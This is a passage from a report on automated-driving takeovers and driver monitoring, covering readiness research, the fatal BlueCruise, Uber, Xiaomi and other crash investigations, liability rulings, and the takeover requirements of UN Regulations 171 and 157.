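| Sleep quality, as rated by the participant | 0.15 |

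Hakiminejad and colleagues see the high figure as a reason to personalise driver monitoring, and a car could use the measure to learn what is normal for its owner. But a measure that hardly changes from night to night cannot show that the owner is less fit to drive today than yesterday. Sleep quality changes more, so it is a better candidate for that, if the changes are real and not noise in people's ratings. The researchers did not test whether any of these measures predicted how people drove.

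The study compared takeover times and reported p-values without effect sizes. Drivers took longest to take over when they had been in conversation and the hazard was the pedestrian. According to the discussion section, conversation generally delayed responses, but no two tasks differed significantly when the hazard was the same. All the significant differences were between the pedestrian and the crash scene, with longer takeover times for the pedestrian.

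Both studies also show how easily recording can fail. Even in a laboratory with researchers present, Azimi and colleagues had to discard the brain recordings of nine participants because of a procedural mistake, and the wristbands of four others did not record at the relevant time.

### Safe-SCAD's attempt to predict the takeover

The Safe-SCAD research project, on the safety of shared control in autonomous driving, tried to predict the takeover itself. In its design, sensors collect data on the driver's body and the car, a neural network predicts how the driver would respond, and a controller decides whether to change the car's speed or alert the driver with sounds, lights or vibrations. The car then measures the driver again and repeats the cycle.

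*DeepTake* (2020) describes a neural network that predicts whether the driver intends to take over, which of three bands the takeover time will fall into, and which of three grades the takeover quality will fall into. Its accuracy was 96% for intention, 93% for time and 83% for quality, which is the most important of the three for safety.

Accuracy can mislead when bad takeovers are rare. If 90 out of 100 takeovers go well, a program that always predicts a good one is 90% accurate but never identifies a bad one. A designer needs to know how many bad takeovers the network classed as good. The network's inputs also included a survey before the drive and the type of task the driver was doing. A production car would have to work out the task from a camera, and few owners would fill in a survey before each trip.

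The project used mathematical verification in two places. For the network, the researchers examined how far its inputs could change before its prediction changed. If $N$ is the network and $x$ a set of measurements, the property to prove is:

$$N(x') = N(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within a distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

This shows that a tiny error in the measured heart rate cannot turn "slow" into "fast", but the original prediction may still be wrong, since a network that classed every sleeping driver as ready would pass easily.

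The project used probabilistic model checking for the controller. The designer lists the states that the driver and car can be in, and the probability of moving from one to another after each kind of alert. Software then computes the risk of each strategy and finds those that meet the safety requirements. This method can account for the network's errors, which is better than trusting its output. But the proof holds only for drivers who behave as the model assumes. If a loud alert restores attention nine times out of ten in the model but only half the time in tired drivers, the controller may fail its requirements on the road.

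### Alerts, training and practice

An attention alert can return a driver's eyes to the road or hands to the wheel, and the camera can confirm that it worked, but the closed-track crashes show that this may not be enough. Evidence on the wording and form of takeover requests is slightly more encouraging, although the gains are small. McDonald and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took over 0.2 seconds sooner when requests combined several kinds of signal than when they used only one, which saves about 7 metres at 130 km/h. Requests that describe the situation or recommend a manoeuvre have led to safer braking decisions, but a display that covered the driver's view of the road slowed the takeover.

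Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, propose adapting takeover requests to the driver and the surroundings. In two simulator studies with 37 and 29 people, they varied the time budget for taking over (4, 8 or 12 seconds) and the position of the display. They recommend longer budgets and a windscreen display for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and a lower display for hazards in simple surroundings. The second recommendation needs caution because shorter budgets were associated with more crashes in other experiments. Drivers in the two studies also took over by pressing a button on the wheel, which they could do without looking at the traffic. AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) covers a system that helps drivers by guiding their gaze during the takeover.

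Training also appears to help. *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (Roberts and Ebadi, 2022) reports that, compared with people who received a user manual or a placebo, people who trained on a computer were more aware of the situation and took back control more effectively when a Level 2 system reached its limits. The comparison with the manual matters more because a manual is what most buyers get.

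Practice can also change where people look. In the US Department of Transportation's *Simulator Study Found That Drivers Directed More Attention to the Road Ahead* (2022), drivers watched the road more as they gained experience over four sessions. They used a Level 1 system that controlled only the speed, so they still had to steer. Drivers who can let go of the wheel may well learn to watch the road less. It is unknown whether any of these gains last through the months that an owner may go without a takeover.

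### What a readiness score would have to predict

A readiness score can justify a handover only if it predicts how safely this driver will handle this traffic when the time allowed for taking over runs out. A driver who is asleep now may be ready in 30 seconds, and one who could manage an empty road may not manage a busy junction. The checks the law requires in Level 3 cars test whether the driver is available, which is a much weaker requirement.

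The car must also compare the handover with what it could do instead. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver is ready, $a$ the risk of a crash if a ready driver takes over, $b$ the risk if an unready one does, and $c$ the risk if the car keeps control. If all crashes are equally bad and $b$ is greater than $a$, handing over is safer when:

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{b-c}{b-a}$$

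Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.1% and $b$ is 10%.

| What the car could do instead | Crash risk $c$ | Handing over is safer if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to a lay-by | 0.2% | 99% |
| Stop in its lane | 1% | 91% |
| Drive on with a failing sensor | 5% | 51% |

A driver with an 80% chance of being ready should therefore get control in the last case but not in the other two, so no fixed threshold on a readiness score can be right for all three.

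If the score rates an unready driver as ready, the car hands control to someone who may crash. If it rates a ready driver as unready, the car may stop on a motorway needlessly, or sound so many alarms that drivers ignore them or cover the camera. The second error is less serious each time but can happen much more often. In 10,000 handovers with 500 unready drivers, a score that correctly identifies 90% of unready drivers and 95% of ready ones would pass 50 unready drivers and reject 475 ready ones. If the alternative to a handover is stopping in the lane, handing over to the 50 unready drivers would cause about 4.5 more crashes than stopping, and stopping for the 475 ready drivers would cause about 4.3 more than handing over.

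Testing such a score would require far more takeovers than these experiments contain. To show with 95% confidence that drivers rated as ready crash in fewer than one in 1,000 takeovers, researchers would need about 3,000 takeovers in a row without a crash. Azimi and colleagues' design allowed for 228. Cars on the road could provide enough takeovers, but if they never hand control to drivers rated as not ready, the data can't show how many of those drivers would have taken over safely.

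## Crashes in which the driver did not catch the system's failure

A driver monitor can rate a driver as attentive seconds before a crash that the driver does nothing to prevent. This happened twice in 2024, eight days apart, when Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars hit stationary vehicles on American motorways at night, killing three people in total. Both cars were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways while a camera checks their gaze. The main source is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

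### Two Fords and three stationary cars

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Local time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in roadworks |
| Longest possible view of the stationary car | About 12 s | About 5 s |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
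| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, a Honda was stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit stretch of road. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas limit. Another motorist came upon the Honda shortly before the Ford did and changed lanes in time.

A car needs about 70 metres to stop from 120 km/h, so the Ford driver had to be braking fully 2.1 seconds before impact. The driver had a clear view for 12 seconds, which left almost 10 seconds to notice the Honda and react. The driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

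The Philadelphia driver had less time. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed both drivers. Another car had just swerved around the stopped cars and lost control, and it may have blocked the Ford driver's view for part of the five seconds. Had the Ford been travelling at the 45 mph limit, the view would have lasted up to 7.9 seconds. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis.

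### What the driver cameras recorded

BlueCruise alerts drivers who look away from the road for five continuous seconds. If they don't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop. But even a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the five-second timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, and never receive an alert.

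The San Antonio driver's eyes moved between the screen and the road in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Time left before impact at the end of the glance |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s |

Only the driver's first glance at the road came early enough that braking could still have prevented the crash. The system classified the driver as attentive throughout these five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

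Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The monitor must also respond when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a monitor that met this test should have reacted. It is less certain that another alert would have helped, because the driver had already received two in those 30 seconds and returned to the screen after each.

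The Philadelphia camera recorded the driver's eyes on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and the system classified the driver as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows the driver's left hand holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked them to look at a phone held there. The system recorded that the person was looking at the road, because the camera sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver, and cannot detect an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

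This test shows that a driver could use a phone in that position without triggering an alert, but not that the Philadelphia driver was doing so. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone, so the NTSB describes phone use as likely.

### Why the cars did not brake

Both cars had automatic emergency braking switched on, and BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control can also brake for traffic ahead. But Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), and the owner's manual did not mention this limit. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving.

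Ford chose the limit to avoid false braking. Radar measures speed well, so it easily distinguishes a moving car from the road around it. A stopped car has the same speed as every sign, bridge and barrier, so the radar must separate them by position, which it measures less precisely. A car braking gently from 120 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 185 metres to stop. At that distance, an error of one degree shifts an object's apparent position sideways by 3.2 metres, almost the width of a lane, so a sign beside the road can appear to be in the car's path.

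A camera can help resolve the ambiguity, but at 185 metres a car 1.8 metres wide takes up only about half a degree of its view, and at night little may be visible except lights. Ford's emergency braking combines the two sensors and acts only at its highest confidence level. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of such systems to respond to a stationary vehicle when the approaching car is travelling at high speed in the dark.

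The log from the Philadelphia car shows how little the system had to work with:

| Time before impact | What the system recorded ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | A moving vehicle to the right, probably the car that had swerved |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle |
| 0.4 and 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle, with confidence 0 out of 5 |
| Last 0.2 s | A request for a collision warning |

Even if the car had braked fully 0.4 seconds before impact, it would have lost little more than 10 km/h. The San Antonio car has no log of the crash because the module that should have stored one recorded nothing about it.

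The problem is harder when the vehicle ahead hides a stopped car and then swerves out of the way, which engineers call a cut-out. The NTSB ruled out a cut-out in the San Antonio crash but could not tell whether one happened in Philadelphia, because the Philadelphia log covers only the last two seconds before the crash.

The American emergency-braking standard, FMVSS 127, would not require a car to avoid either crash, because both Fords were travelling at more than 62 mph. It does require some braking at such speeds, without specifying how much, and that braking might have saved lives. The NTSB calculates that a car doing 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, this lower impact speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

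### Probable causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted as a result, and did not respond. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's impairment and distraction, along with overreliance on BlueCruise. The driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without enforcing speed limits contributed.

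Ford offers a cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise works without it. Even when this cruise control is on, the driver can set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph, so it could have allowed 65 mph in the Philadelphia roadworks.

The NTSB asked Ford to make the driver monitors in its new cars add up short glances away from the road and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It also asked Ford to let BlueCruise work only with emergency braking on and to allow less speeding. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitors and crash recording in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for designing such systems. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

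*NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores) quotes a Ford spokesperson stressing that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The absence of defects is compatible with the criticism, since a cruise control that does not respond to a stopped car at 75 mph is working as Ford designed it. NHTSA has opened its own investigation of BlueCruise.

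Neither Ford driver had switched off emergency braking, though BlueCruise would have allowed it. In an earlier crash, in March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. When it detected an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed hard braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its own system prevented the collision in 17. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors had already decided not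 to charge Uber.

### A warning that came too late

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 in China's Anhui province warned its driver about an obstacle only a few seconds before hitting it. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway, driven by Xiaomi's Level 2 system. Shine reports that roadworks had closed the carriageway and diverted traffic into the opposite one. The car hit a concrete barrier at an estimated 97 km/h and caught fire, and all three people in it died.

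Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, which 孙 and 张 (2025), in *小米SU7高速碰撞起火酿惨剧*, reproduce. The system had issued a mild distraction alert 16 minutes before the crash and a reminder to hold the wheel about eight minutes before it. The last seconds went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
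| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right and the brake pedal is at 38% |
| Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The driver therefore responded in about one second, well under the average of 2.7 seconds in takeover experiments. The distances below assume that the car covered 32 metres in the first second and that its overall average speed was midway between its initial and final speeds.

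| Interval | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to first driver input | About 1 s | 32 m |
| First driver input to impact | 1 to 3 s | 27 to 86 m |
| Warning to impact | 2 to 4 s | 59 to 118 m |

The two-second uncertainty makes a great difference. Stopping from 116 km/h takes 65 metres under hard braking. If the barrier was 59 metres away when the warning came, even a driver who braked fully at once would have hit it at about 35 km/h. After a one-second delay, the impact speed would have been almost 90 km/h. If the barrier was 118 metres away, a driver who braked fully after one second could have stopped with about 20 metres to spare. But a driver who has just taken over may need part of that time to identify the obstacle and decide whether to steer or brake.

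Emergency braking was not a dependable backup either. According to the Southern Metropolis Daily article *小米SU7事故后* (南方都市报, 2025), Xiaomi said the car's emergency braking did not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. The company's published timeline does not mention emergency braking for the concrete barrier.

These figures all come from Xiaomi, which has an interest in how people understand the crash. Jiemian reported that authorities in the city of Tongling had set up a special team and that the case was still under investigation.

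OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) links the crash to stricter rules that Chinese regulators were finalising that July. In April 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and tightened controls on software updates. In September, it published a draft of a compulsory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and includes tests of the systems on tracks and public roads. Better driver monitoring would probably have helped little in the SU7's last seconds, because the driver reacted quickly. A test that required cars to detect closed lanes from farther away would address this crash more directly.

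### Poor visibility and add-on automation

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The system relies on cameras. It allegedly fails to warn drivers in time when the cameras' view becomes too poor, and may not warn them at all. The agency has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

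Drivers cannot see the camera's image, so they may not know when it is poor. When low sun washes it out, someone wearing sunglasses may still see the road well and have no reason to suspect a problem. This weakens the reply Tesla could make, that a Level 2 driver must watch the road without waiting for an alert and that anyone can see fog. A warning about poor image quality is also more reasonable to expect than one about a stopped car the system has failed to recognise, because software can measure image quality more easily, while a system will sometimes miss a car without any sign of the error.

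Comma.ai, an American company, sells a device that adds steering and speed control to more than 325 existing car models, using open-source software called openpilot. The device is in more than 30,000 vehicles, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. NHTSA began investigating the company on 21 September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes all five as crashes into stopped vehicles, whereas Infobae also mentions slow-moving ones.

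In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights flashing. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified.

Comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect the system's performance. The device has a camera that checks for distracted or drowsy drivers. NHTSA has not yet determined whether there is a defect, and must first establish which hardware and software each car was using. If the modified software caused some of the crashes, it will be harder to decide who should fix the problem, because a recall normally requires a manufacturer to repair its own product, and here one company made the car, another sold the device, and volunteers changed the code.

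### Do Level 2 systems change the crash rate?

These crashes show how Level 2 systems fail, but not how often, or whether drivers crash more or less often with them. The best independent evidence suggests that the systems make little difference. A 2024 IIHS study, cited by the NTSB, compared 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After the researchers allowed for factors such as better headlights, the Level 2 cars did not crash less often. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which uses insurance claims, has also found little sign that Level 2 systems add to the benefit of crash-avoidance features.

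These comparisons cover cars that had the equipment, whether or not the driver was using it. If drivers used it for only a tenth of their travel, even a large effect would be hard to detect in the total. The cars are also fairly old, so the results may not apply to newer systems, which could drive better but also make drivers less attentive.

Manufacturers' figures look far more favourable. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its older Level 2 system, and one for every 993,000 miles that Teslas travelled without it, a ratio of more than six to one. But drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

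An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose cars crash once every 5 million miles on motorways and once every 800,000 miles on other roads, and that automation makes no difference on either. If 95% of automated miles and 20% of manual miles are on motorways, the rates are:

| | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| With automation | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.25 | 4.0 million |
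| Without automation | 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.04 | 0.96 million |

The automation appears four times as safe even though it has no effect. Drivers may also switch it off in heavy rain or complicated traffic, so the manual figures would include more of the harder miles. When a driver catches the system's mistake, the automated miles look safer. Tesla's figures therefore measure how safe the driver and the machine are together, on the roads where drivers choose to use the system. Comparing Teslas with the average American car adds problems, because the average car is older and the two sets of figures may define a crash differently.

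Government data cannot yet settle the question. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35 and nine manufacturers fewer than ten each. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to differences in how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

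The database also doesn't include how many miles people drove with each system, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report these miles. In 2026, the NTSB closed that recommendation, marking NHTSA's response unacceptable, and replaced it with requests about crash recording and notification.

In several studies that the NTSB cites, drivers did more things unrelated to driving when a Level 2 system was on. In an IIHS survey, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Another study found that drivers stayed more engaged when they could easily share the steering with the machine, although the car then held its lane less precisely. This finding supports haptic shared control, but only for systems that keep the driver's hands on the wheel.

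### Who answers for the crash

At Level 2 the law generally treats the person behind the wheel as the driver. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was pending, with no trial date. In China, people in the industry told 南方都市报 that the driver is responsible at Level 2. But they said the rules did not specify who is liable when a system asks the driver to take over and the driver does not respond in time.

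A manufacturer can face a claim even when the driver is responsible for the crash. In Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Model S using Autopilot went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her companion. The driver had dropped a phone and was reaching for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

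In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla, for a defective design and inadequate warnings. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

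This verdict is especially relevant to cars that share control because the driver, as in Katy, overrode the automation by pressing the accelerator. Tesla treated this as proof that the driver was in charge. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury evidently accepted that a driver can have final control over the car and still make a mistake for which the manufacturer is partly responsible. Other juries do not have to follow the verdict, and a case with a less distracted driver or clearer warnings could end differently.

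### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for approving Level 2 systems in the EU and other countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze to check that the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the car must tell them within five seconds to look back. If the driver does not respond, the car must escalate its warnings and finally bring itself to a safe stop. If the driver repeatedly fails to pay attention, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip.

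The regulation also bars manufacturers from misleading customers about what a system can do, and requires them to report serious safety incidents after the cars go on sale. Later amendments allow some systems to start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves on motorways. Since July 2026, separate EU rules have required all new cars to warn distracted drivers, even when no automation is on.

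The five-second limit matches the one in Ford's system, and it works only if the camera can distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. It also lets a car travelling at 120 km/h cover 167 metres, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. Euro NCAP's three-second limit reduces this to 100 metres, which is still too far if the driver looked down just as a stopped car came within range.

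## Level 3 cars and the ten-second takeover request

A Level 2 driver who looks away for five seconds gets an alert, but a Level 3 driver may watch a film. A Level 3 car therefore has to detect a stopped vehicle by itself, and if the driver has to take over, the car must keep driving until the driver is ready. UN Regulation 157, the main international rule for such cars, came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

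The regulation covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the version in United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the limit to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) reports that later supplements have changed some details, including the roads on which a car may change lanes by itself.

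### What the car must handle alone

The system has to do all the driving while it is on. It must stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed it operates at, which the cruise control in the two Fords could not do above 65 mph. A manufacturer therefore has to set the system's top speed according to how far ahead the sensors can reliably recognise an obstacle. Braking at 5 m/s², the most the regulation allows outside an emergency, a car needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. The longer stopping distance at high speed helps explain why the first systems worked only in slow traffic.

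The regulation also specifies how well the car must cope when another vehicle cuts in. It must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than:

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

The first term, $v/2a$, is the last moment to brake at 6 m/s², and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react. If the Level 3 car is doing 95 km/h and the other vehicle 60, the limit is 1.16 seconds, or a gap of about 11 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If someone cuts in closer than that, a crash may be unavoidable, but the system is not allowed to switch itself off in response.

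### A planned handover

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event is one known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the car will leave the motorway. The car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

The request starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it normally may not stop. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request started. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

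These figures determine the latest point at which the car can make the request, assuming it holds its speed for the full ten seconds.

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Latest point for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m before the exit |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m before the exit |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m before the exit |

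At 95 km/h, the handover would then go like this:

| Time | Distance to the exit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 351 m | A light and a sound begin, and the film stops |
| 2.7 s | 280 m | A driver with the average takeover time from the experiments touches the controls |
| 4 s | 245 m | The request escalates, and the seat or wheel vibrates |
| 10 s | 87 m | If nobody has taken over, the hazard lights come on and the car starts to brake |
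| 16.6 s | 0 m | The car is stationary |

A manufacturer can have the car make the request much earlier, because the exit is on the map, and the experiments suggest that asking too early does little harm.

The driver can still take over after the ten seconds, while the car is braking. If a driver is unusually slow to take over, the car stops, whereas the SAE definition would have allowed the system to disengage. The regulation therefore closes the gap Inagaki identified, in which neither the driver nor the machine is in control.

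Stopping is also risky, because the car must choose the safest place it can reach, and that may be the lane it is already in. The two Fords both hit cars that were standing in a motorway lane at night. A system that works above 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder if there is one and traffic allows. Once the car has stopped, it may not set off again without the driver, and the system stays unavailable until the driver has restarted the car.

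### An unplanned handover

Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load that has fallen off a lorry. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects one.

Suppose the car is doing 95 km/h when it detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead. Traffic prevents it from changing lanes, and the driver is reading a paperback, so the car cannot interrupt the reading by switching off a screen. At a constant speed it would reach the obstruction in 7.6 seconds, less than the ten seconds allowed for the takeover, so it has to start slowing down at once. The table assumes gentle braking at 2 m/s².

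| Time | Speed | Distance to the obstruction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 95 km/h | 200 m | The car makes the request and begins to brake |
| 4 s | 66 km/h | 110 m | The request escalates |
| 7 s | 45 km/h | 64 m | About one in 12 of the older readers in the takeover experiments would still not have responded |
| 10 s | 23 km/h | 36 m | The minimum risk manoeuvre may begin |
| 13.2 s | 0 km/h | 26 m | The car is stationary |

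A Level 3 driver who takes over after three seconds is travelling at 73 km/h, with 130 metres left before the obstruction. The Xiaomi driver, who reacted in about one second, had at most 86 metres and was going much faster. The Level 3 driver has more room only because the car detected the obstruction early and could have dealt with it alone.

### When there are not ten seconds

If the car can avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more, the regulation treats the collision risk as imminent. At 95 km/h this applies to a stationary obstacle less than 70 metres away. The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving, without waiting for the driver. When the danger is over, the system continues driving.

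After an ordinary fault, such as the loss of a single sensor, the car must immediately make a takeover request but keep driving safely while the driver responds. After a severe fault, such as a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. The car may then no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. The regulation allows for this, so the driver may not get ten seconds of competent driving from the car. Manufacturers can make such failures rarer by duplicating parts. Mercedes fitted its Level 3 cars with duplicate electrical supply, steering and braking systems, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

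A failure without warning is worse. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must return control and to check itself continuously, but the software can still fail to do so. If the car overlooks a stopped lorry, the driver may be legally reading a book, whereas an attentive Level 2 driver might have caught the mistake.

### How the car checks on the driver

The car must make a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking, closed eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. At least two signs must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request.

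In the slowest case the regulation allows, a driver who falls asleep just after making a movement could go 30 seconds without a warning. The warning could last 15 seconds and the takeover request another ten, so 55 seconds would pass before the car began to stop. At 95 km/h, it would travel about 1.5 kilometres in that time. This is harmless if the road stays clear. A good eyelid camera would detect sleep much sooner, and the regulation lets the car act on that evidence at any time.

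The car checks the driver a second time at the handover. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the car may release control once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. Someone who looks up from a book and grabs the wheel can pass in a second or two, before working out why the car issued the request.

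### What counts as an override

The regulation's introduction promises that the driver can override the system at any time. The detailed rules are more complicated:

| What the driver does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Presses the off switch while in control of the steering | The system switches off |
| Turns the wheel hard enough and long enough | The driver overrides the steering and the system switches off |
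| Brakes harder than the system | The driver overrides the speed control, and the car makes a takeover request |
| Presses the accelerator | The driver may override the speed control, and the car makes a takeover request |
| Uses the indicator | The car makes a takeover request |

Overriding the system with a pedal switches it off only if the driver is also holding the wheel, so a careless press doesn't leave the car with nobody steering. The force needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the driver is paying attention, so a driver who falls asleep and slumps against the wheel is less likely to take control by accident.

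Regulation 157 also lets the system reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if that input would create an imminent risk of collision. For example, if a takeover request startles a driver into jerking the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane, the car may hold its course, as a safety filter would. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed, whereas SAE's definition of Level 3 has the system disengage immediately when the driver asks.

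When the Level 3 system switches off, the car must not automatically switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise, a driver who has just taken over might wrongly assume they were doing all of the driving, or none of it. The steering support is allowed to fade out, but emergency braking must stay on.

### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot was the first system that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved under these rules. The original approval was for speeds up to 60 km/h, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*. Sales began in Germany in May 2022, and Fortune (2024) put the price at €5,000 to €7,000 for three years.

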